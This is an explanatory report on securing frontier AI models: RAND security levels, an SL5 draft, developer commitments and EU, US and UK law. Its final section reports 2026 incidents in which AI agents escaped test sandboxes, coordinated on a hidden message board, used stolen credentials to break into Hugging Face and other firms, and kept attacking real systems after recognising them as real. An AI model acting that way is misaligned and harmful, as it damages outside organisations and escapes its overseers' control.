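RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) sets out what developers would need to start building to make it possible. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This first draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

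The design has an inner and an outer zone. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI models can run experiments in confined environments. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, nobody may write code there interactively, and hardware limits the data that comes out. Each enclave stays within a single facility. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

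The buildings follow American rules for handling secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and no wireless equipment. Two people with the highest of five grades of clearance must be present at all times. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as another kind of insider. The same barriers would hinder it, although the draft has no measures designed specifically for that case.

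Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company may be unable to vet its staff well enough without government help, and that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned data before it enters the network. They are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. If developers have to move the data on physical media instead, training a model across several sites may become impractical.

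The most serious drawback is that a network with no outside connection cannot serve customers. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could continue to run models for users at all under SL5. The 2026 draft covers training and internal use, on the expectation that the most advanced models will increasingly be valuable for the research they do inside the company. But if the company also sold access to the same model, it would need a copy of the weights outside the network, and a thief would target that copy. RAND had proposed sealed devices that hold the weights and answer requests but cannot release the weights, though in 2024 it knew of no existing version.

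SL5 would also slow research. Thiergart thinks dividing up information as strictly as secret American programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not US citizens, and few want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft partly addresses this by letting city offices join the isolated network over encrypted links, provided the offices meet the same physical standards.

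Nevo replies in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States can develop the tools now without using all of them at once, so research need not slow down until the danger justifies it. This answers part of the objection, but keeping that option open is itself expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and doubts that anyone will build them without government support. They may also come too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. However, MATS, a research training programme, reports that the task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers.

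All this effort might still fail against a determined state. Intruders have got into American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which took security seriously. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

Defences can make theft rarer without making it impossible. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. To steal weights from a developer at SL4, such a state would have to use one of its few largest operations. That is a good reason to pay for SL4, but it is less reassuring for the owner of the world's most capable model, which could well be worth one of those operations.

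### Protecting what researchers know

The methods for building a model are harder to protect than the weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's scale to these methods, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They list 44 routes of attack. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to methods, including getting staff to reveal secrets in conversation, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, and recruiting or questioning former employees.

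Their five insight security levels are designed against the same five grades of attacker, and a developer adds them to its protection for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. At the third, the company formally classifies its secrets, divides up its networks and sets up a programme against insider threats. The top two levels require isolated buildings and could also restrict travel, remote work and whom researchers may talk to.

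The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means letting as few people as possible know the whole of a method. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect methods, because a link that needs 11.6 days to carry a terabyte can carry the text of a novel in about a second, and a valuable method may be much shorter than a novel. The experts thought that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

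Security must extend beyond the server rooms. At SL3, RAND recommends sweeping the premises that house the weights for hidden devices, for example once a month. The recorder found at OpenAI in September was in a conference room. A company's own AI tools can also undo technical barriers. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code may reveal a secret to an employee who isn't authorized to see it.

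A stolen method is worth more than stolen weights to a thief with the chips and engineers to use it, because it can improve every later model. Otherwise, the weights are worth more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They do not say which insights a company should keep secret. Companies have to weigh this, because restrictions that stop leaks also stop researchers from learning from each other.

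### What the developers promise

Leading developers do not publish their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun SL4, and some were well behind. The estimate is an informal judgement by someone who works with the companies, and it is a year and a half old.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced protections it calls ASL-3, which include limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' machines, and approval by two people for sensitive steps. It described them as protecting weights against non-state attackers. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It also says that safety would likely require security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could design new biological weapons or take over AI research.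 It recommends this level for the whole industry but declines to commit to it unilaterally.

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, on the grounds that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead. The argument has some force, but it applies to every developer, and if they all accept it, none will be the first to pause.

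Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. The roadmap includes "moonshot" security projects, because the company may one day be a target for the world's best-resourced attackers. One aims to verify that nobody has altered the text going into and out of its models. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it now cryptographically signs all such internal traffic, and added goals for the physical security of its data centres.

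Simpler failures can occur alongside such projects. In March 2026 outside researchers found nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's unpublished files open to anyone with the right web address, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The files came from the system behind the company's website, not the servers that hold its weights, so the lapse is weak evidence of how well it guards its models. But the lowest security levels are supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

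OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less when Nevo compared the companies' published plans in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, a level that would not protect them against crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's plan included no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo had helped create the scale used to judge both plans. A company may also do more than it promises, though outsiders can hold it only to what it has published.

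Nevo expects competition to keep these promises modest. A developer bears the full cost of its security but only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that do not. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge every leading developer's case for safety, possibly under national regulation.

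## What security does the law require of AI operators?

European and American law do not yet specify how well a developer must protect its model weights. The European Union (EU) has enacted general security duties for AI, but it has postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The United States has no general federal duty to secure AI systems, but California requires the largest developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Britain relies on a voluntary code.

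### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do, and Article 15 sets its security rule for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing between job applicants or judging creditworthiness (Annex III), or because it belongs to a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device (Annex I). The duty falls on the "provider", roughly the company that markets the system or puts it into service under its own name. The kitchen firm's price-collecting agent would not be high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it, but the article would apply to an agent that sorted the firm's job applications.

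Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as protection against accidents and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate attacks. Providers must, where appropriate, use technical measures against the attacks the article lists, which include data poisoning, tampering with a trained model, inputs designed to mislead it, and attempts to extract confidential information. Prompt injection is not named, but it fits the article's general description of outsiders exploiting a weakness to change what a system does.

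The list also contains "model flaws", a term with no settled technical meaning. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a weakness as specific to AI if it would disappear when the model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. An instruction planted in a web page would no longer work, so that weakness is specific to AI, but a stolen administrator's password would still work. The provider has to deal with both kinds of weakness, since the duty covers the whole system, including its databases and network connections.

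None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Under the same regulation, Article 15 no longer applies directly to most machinery, and the European Commission is required to add equivalent provisions to the machinery rules.

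Older systems get a further exemption. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it may go on selling identical units without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption suits AI systems less well than simple appliances, because attackers keep finding new methods while the design stays the same. It may also discourage improvements, since replacing an old model with one more resistant to prompt injection might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

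National authorities will enforce Article 15 in most cases. The Commission's AI Office will enforce it where the same company or group of companies built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure. The AI Office may inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The AI Office may also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it defies certain orders.

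One of the 2026 amendments concerns the warnings that a developer must pass on when a business turns the developer's general assistant into a high-risk system. The business becomes the provider of that system, and the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. A developer that knew its agents sometimes used passwords they found would presumably have to say so. But a developer can avoid the duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

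### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A model poses systemic risk if its abilities could significantly affect the market, public health, safety, security or society as a whole. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add models below that line. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, which reproduces an explanatory note from the act, the protection should extend to the model's physical infrastructure. The recital also mentions theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and attempts to get round safety measures.

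Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the July regulation did not postpone it. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to impose fines since August 2026, up to the same maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

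The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the most detailed account of what "adequate" might mean. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. Signatories promise to set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. On RAND's scale, this comes closest to SL3. The goal must also account for other attackers the company expects given its models' capabilities, so the code may require stronger security for a model that states would want to steal.

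An appendix lists measures for reaching the goal, and a signatory may replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective. The measures include keeping a register of every place that holds a copy of the weights, encrypting the copies, restricting the interfaces to them, checking the backgrounds of people who could reach them, and having outsiders test the signatory's security. The appendix treats a model that might copy itself out as one of the insider threats, and suggests sandboxes as protection.

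The code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption follows from the rule's purpose, since stealing such a model would give a thief little new ability. However, it also means the code does not require the owner to protect the model from tampering.

Providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the act, but according to the July regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance. A signatory that followed every measure could still be found to have inadequate protection, and a company that has not signed may show compliance in another way.

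### How much do "appropriate" and "adequate" demand?

Article 15 requires "appropriate" cybersecurity and Article 55 an "adequate" level. Nolte and colleagues consider whether these words set different standards. In ordinary English, "adequate" suggests good enough, while "appropriate" suggests suited to a particular situation. A lower standard in Article 55 would make some sense, because providers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every use. But the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use the same word in both articles, and Recital 115 uses both English words in one sentence. These are good reasons to treat the two terms as equivalent, though the act doesn't settle the question.

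Neither word specifies how much security is required. The provider has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave some risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues defend this flexibility because nobody can anticipate every attack or guarantee complete protection against a known one. Still, it makes the duty hard to apply to an actual system. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. Article 15 sets no permissible rate, so it is unclear whether a recruitment agent built on Sol would break the law once the article applies. A regulator could argue that Opus 5 showed the state of the art. The provider could reply that its agent had no power to reject anyone or send data outside the company, so a hijacking would do little harm. I would be surprised if either argument won on the wording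 alone.

The wording also seems to require more care against accidents than against attacks. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues attribute this difference to providers having more control over their own mistakes than over an attacker's methods.

A more practical gap concerns staff. Article 15 requires both technical and organisational measures against accidents, but its cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical solutions. Much of what RAND recommends against insiders is organisational, such as background checks and approval by two people. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the word "cybersecurity" implies such measures. They point out that deployers must take organisational measures to use a system according to its instructions. That closes part of the gap, but it does little against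 a dishonest employee at the company that built the system.

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general words into requirements that an engineer can check. A provider that follows a standard approved by the Commission is presumed to comply, a benefit that a code of practice cannot give. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the work is continuing.

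Even finished standards may not settle the required level of security for long, because, as Nolte and colleagues warn, they can fall behind the technology. A requirement to limit what a hijacked system can do would probably last longer than a list of known prompt injections to test against.

### Other European security laws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely and fix weaknesses as they are found. Services that run entirely on a company's own servers generally fall outside the Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers it. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act can reach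 €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states carry out through national law, concerns organisations more than products. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health, cloud computing and data centres. These organisations must manage the risks to the networks they depend on. AI development is not a listed sector, but a developer that sells computing services or runs data centres may come under the directive. A hospital that uses an AI agent would have to include it in its security planning, whether or not the AI Act classed the agent as high-risk.

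NIS2 expressly requires organisational measures, which makes their omission from Article 15 less serious for companies that both laws cover. The EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) also expressly requires such measures, and it obliges nearly every business that handles personal data to protect it. For many deployers the GDPR is the more immediate duty, because it already applies, whatever kind of AI they use. But it protects only personal data, which a developer's model weights or a wholesaler's price list often won't contain. Under NIS2, the maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover, and the GDPR sets its maximum for poor security at the same figures.

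### Security plans in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main security duty falls on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from theft or alteration by outsiders or staff (Mayer Brown, 2025).

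New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version in March 2026. The June 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to describe "in detail" how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security.

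Both laws therefore require a developer to keep its own promises. Suppose two companies have equally valuable models. One publishes a plan that would stop criminals and carries it out. The other promises protection against states and falls short, so it has broken the law and the first has not, even though it ends up somewhat better defended. This gives lawyers a reason to keep plans modest, in addition to the competitive pressure that Nevo describes. Publicity creates the opposite incentive, since customers, investors and journalists can compare the plans and ask why one company promises less.

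It is unclear how well readers can compare the defences that developers describe, because New York allows a developer to black out passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or its own cybersecurity. The developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete account of a company's defences would help a thief. But a careful security team would remove the same details that a reader needs to judge those defences.

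New York's attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to follow the published plan and making a materially misleading statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. The New York act does not let people sue if their data leaked because a developer ignored its plan, but it does not affect claims under other laws.

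Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the act, may become a leading AI regulator, as it did in cybersecurity. The act gives the department broad power to make rules, but its examples concern reporting and publication, so a rule that set a minimum security level might face a court challenge.

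California's limit of 10^26 operations may exclude increasingly capable models over time, even though it counts later training as well as the original run. If methods keep improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, after about 27 months a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25, the EU's limit. The EU can still designate a model below its limit. California's legislature anticipated this problem in a finding, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

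### What federal law adds

Congress has passed no general law on the security of AI systems, though several bills would create one. Existing federal rules cover particular kinds of information, such as patients' records and bank customers' data. A company must protect this information whether it stores it in an ordinary database or gives it to an AI agent. The rules do not require anyone to protect model weights as such.

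The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against most businesses under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 prohibits deceptive practices, so a company that advertises security it does not have may break the law even if nobody has hacked its systems. It also prohibits unfair practices. Careless security is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can treat poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice.

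The required level of security is uncertain here too. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable data security programme, finding the order too vague to enforce. The FTC can avoid this problem by listing specific measures in its orders, but an order binds only the company that receives it. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, only for breaking an order or a specific rule.

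The FTC's power over deception may matter more to AI developers, because they now publish so much about their security. A false claim that a chatbot keeps conversations encrypted would be a fairly ordinary deception case. A case over a false claim about the security of model weights would be harder to bring, since the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to influence consumers. It would also be difficult to treat a missed goal in Anthropic's roadmap as deception, because Anthropic describes the roadmap as a set of goals rather than firm commitments.

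An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot by itself repeal a state's law. But if the challenges succeeded before Congress acted, developers would lose their main American duty to describe how they protect their weights, and no federal duty would replace it.

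### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. It recommends that companies train their staff in AI-specific threats, keep track of their models and data, check their suppliers, test systems before release and monitor them afterwards. When they retire a model, they should dispose of it and its data securely.

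The code assigns these tasks to particular parties, which the AI Act's general wording often does not. A "system operator" in the code is the business that puts an AI system to use, which the AI Act would call a deployer. Under the code, developers and system operators should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its work requires, and assess the risk of granting them. The kitchen firm gave its agent access to the whole internet and no rule on passwords, so it would have had trouble showing that it had followed this advice.

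ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard gives companies outside Britain a common list to follow, and a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. A court might consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done. The standard does not fill the gap in Article 15, because the Commission's request for standards went to the other two bodies.

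The list is more specific than "appropriate cybersecurity", but it sets only a baseline. A company could follow it and still be an easy target for a state, because it doesn't set separate measures for each grade of attacker, as RAND does.

### Internal models and outsiders

A model can be dangerous even if its developer uses it only internally, and a system that is secure against intruders can still damage other people's systems. The table shows how far each set of rules covers these two risks.

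| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Models used only inside the company | Damage to outsiders' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Research and development largely excluded | Only indirectly, through the duty to prevent faults and attacks |
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Research before release largely excluded | Covered if the risk is systemic |
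| Cyber Resilience Act | Most duties start in December 2027 | Not covered unless sold as a product | Interruptions to other devices and networks |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Covered as part of a listed organisation's networks | Effects on customers and other services |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covered | Catastrophic risks only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Covered | Catastrophic risks only |
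| FTC Act, section 5 | In force | Covered if consumers are likely to suffer | Covered if consumers suffer substantial injury |
| UK code | Voluntary | Academic research that nobody will deploy is excluded | Limits on an agent's permissions |

The AI Act is weakest on internal research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore keep the world's most capable model for its own research and possibly have no duty under Article 55 to protect it. But one of the act's recitals treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. Recital 115 also refers to a model's entire lifecycle, so a developer that eventually sells a model may have to show that it protected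 the weights before the sale. A model that never leaves the laboratory remains the difficult case, and the SL5 Task Force expects such models to become more valuable.

The exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits that meaning badly, even though the models ended up in the real world. They escaped by accident from an internal test in which the company had confined them to a sandbox, and one of them was unreleased, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes.

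The American state laws go further on internal use. In both states, a large developer must describe how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Its plan must cover the risk that the model evades oversight during internal use. New York will also require a confidential summary of these internal risks, normally every three months. Developers must address these risks even if the model has no customers, but they still decide how strong their safeguards should be.

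Protection for outsiders is narrower. An agent that breaks into another company with a found password may be working exactly as its security team configured it, with its weights safe and no one attacking it. Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph concerns attacks on the AI system itself, so it does not obviously apply. The robustness requirement might apply if a regulator regarded the intrusion as a fault, but it covers only high-risk systems and has no counterpart for general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity more broadly, to include protecting "other persons affected by cyber threats", whether or not the threat is intentional. A court could use that definition to interpret the AI Act, although Article 15's own wording supports a narrower reading.

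For the most capable models, another part of Article 55 gives outsiders more protection. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, separately from securing the model. The Code of Practice lists large-scale cyberattacks and humans losing control of a model among these risks. A developer therefore has to consider the harm its model could do to outsiders, but only if that harm could be large enough to count as systemic.

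California and New York set a higher and more definite threshold. They define a catastrophic risk as one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition expressly includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, but an ordinary intrusion would fall far below the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

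The Cyber Resilience Act has no such threshold. It will require manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of other devices and networks. That rule suits attacks such as hijacked cameras flooding a website with traffic, but an agent that quietly copies files doesn't interrupt any service. The wholesaler whose price list the kitchen firm's agent copied would probably get no protection from this rule, Article 15 or the state laws. The British advice on permissions might have kept the agent out if the firm had chosen to follow it.

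## What have AI agents done to other organisations' networks, and why?

In 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' systems during security tests. Most of them used an internet connection that the testers had left open by mistake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July instead broke out of a closed environment, shared what they learned with one another and kept up the attack for days.

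### A hacking test with the safeguards off

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its commercial products. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides for customers' agents, according to its technical report of 26 August.

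This left the sandbox as the main means of containing the agents. It had no direct connection to the internet, but agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal store that did have a connection. Many agents used that store with the same credentials. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents but did not run it on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

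The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. It accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

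### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came during training, not in a hacking test. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach without the internet. The agent tried to get out through the package store and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that were supposed to work alone were soon using the store to exchange messages.

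Some of these agents had used outsiders' credentials about two months before the July attack. On 13 May, one used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to search for a missing file. On 26 May, others found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

Also on 26 May, agents first reached the internet through the package store. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the board or its importance. OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model therefore trained while both the message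 board and the route to the internet were open.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design, which may have made the alert look less serious. Still, by then people at the company had seen its agents communicate through a channel nobody had given them and reach the internet without permission, though different people had seen different parts of this.

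The agents' traffic overloaded the store on 4 July. Investigators found an unauthorised user account with administrator powers, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the store also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It had repaired the store but had not yet recognised that agents from separate tests were working together. The research model had already been through training that made such cooperation more likely.

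### Three days in July

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. The agents got out of the sandbox through previously unknown flaws in shared software. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task created a new message board by posting a request for help. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 more messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, by METR's count.

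On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July it took confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent repeated this, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon one agent was running its own commands on the servers. Within 13 hours of that, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

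OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that serve its users, and had taken full control of at least one. They had also collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, according to the Hugging Face account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

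In late July OpenAI reported that, in the same incident, its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Agents were also attacking OpenAI's own network, where they eventually read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator privileges, so ending the earlier runs had not ended their effects.

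### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion with the help of AI and could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind it, but not whose model the agents were using. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to running GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on their own machines.

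The disclosure described an intruder moving through Hugging Face's clusters "over a weekend". The company's later timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The timeline also covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. These figures are compatible because the longest period includes the agents' preparations on other machines, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11 to 13 July.

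The disagreement over how OpenAI found out is harder to resolve. When OpenAI first acknowledged its role, on 21 July, it wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, alleges that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later.

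OpenAI's August report supports part of each version. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network. The activity had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because they were part of the break-in it had disclosed. So OpenAI detected the trouble in its own network but needed Hugging Face's help to identify the victim. It could have detected the trouble much earlier, given what its staff had seen in May and June.

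### An outside tester's open door

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All six involved test environments supplied by Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

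In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the invented company it was supposed to attack, but found a real one with a matching domain name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Twice it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

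In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company. Early in the run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that such an attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise.

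Irregular's tests produced similar break-ins by other developers' models. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website because the site happened to share its name with an invented target, and had used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a third party's service after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), citing unnamed sources rather than Meta, adds that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal environment.

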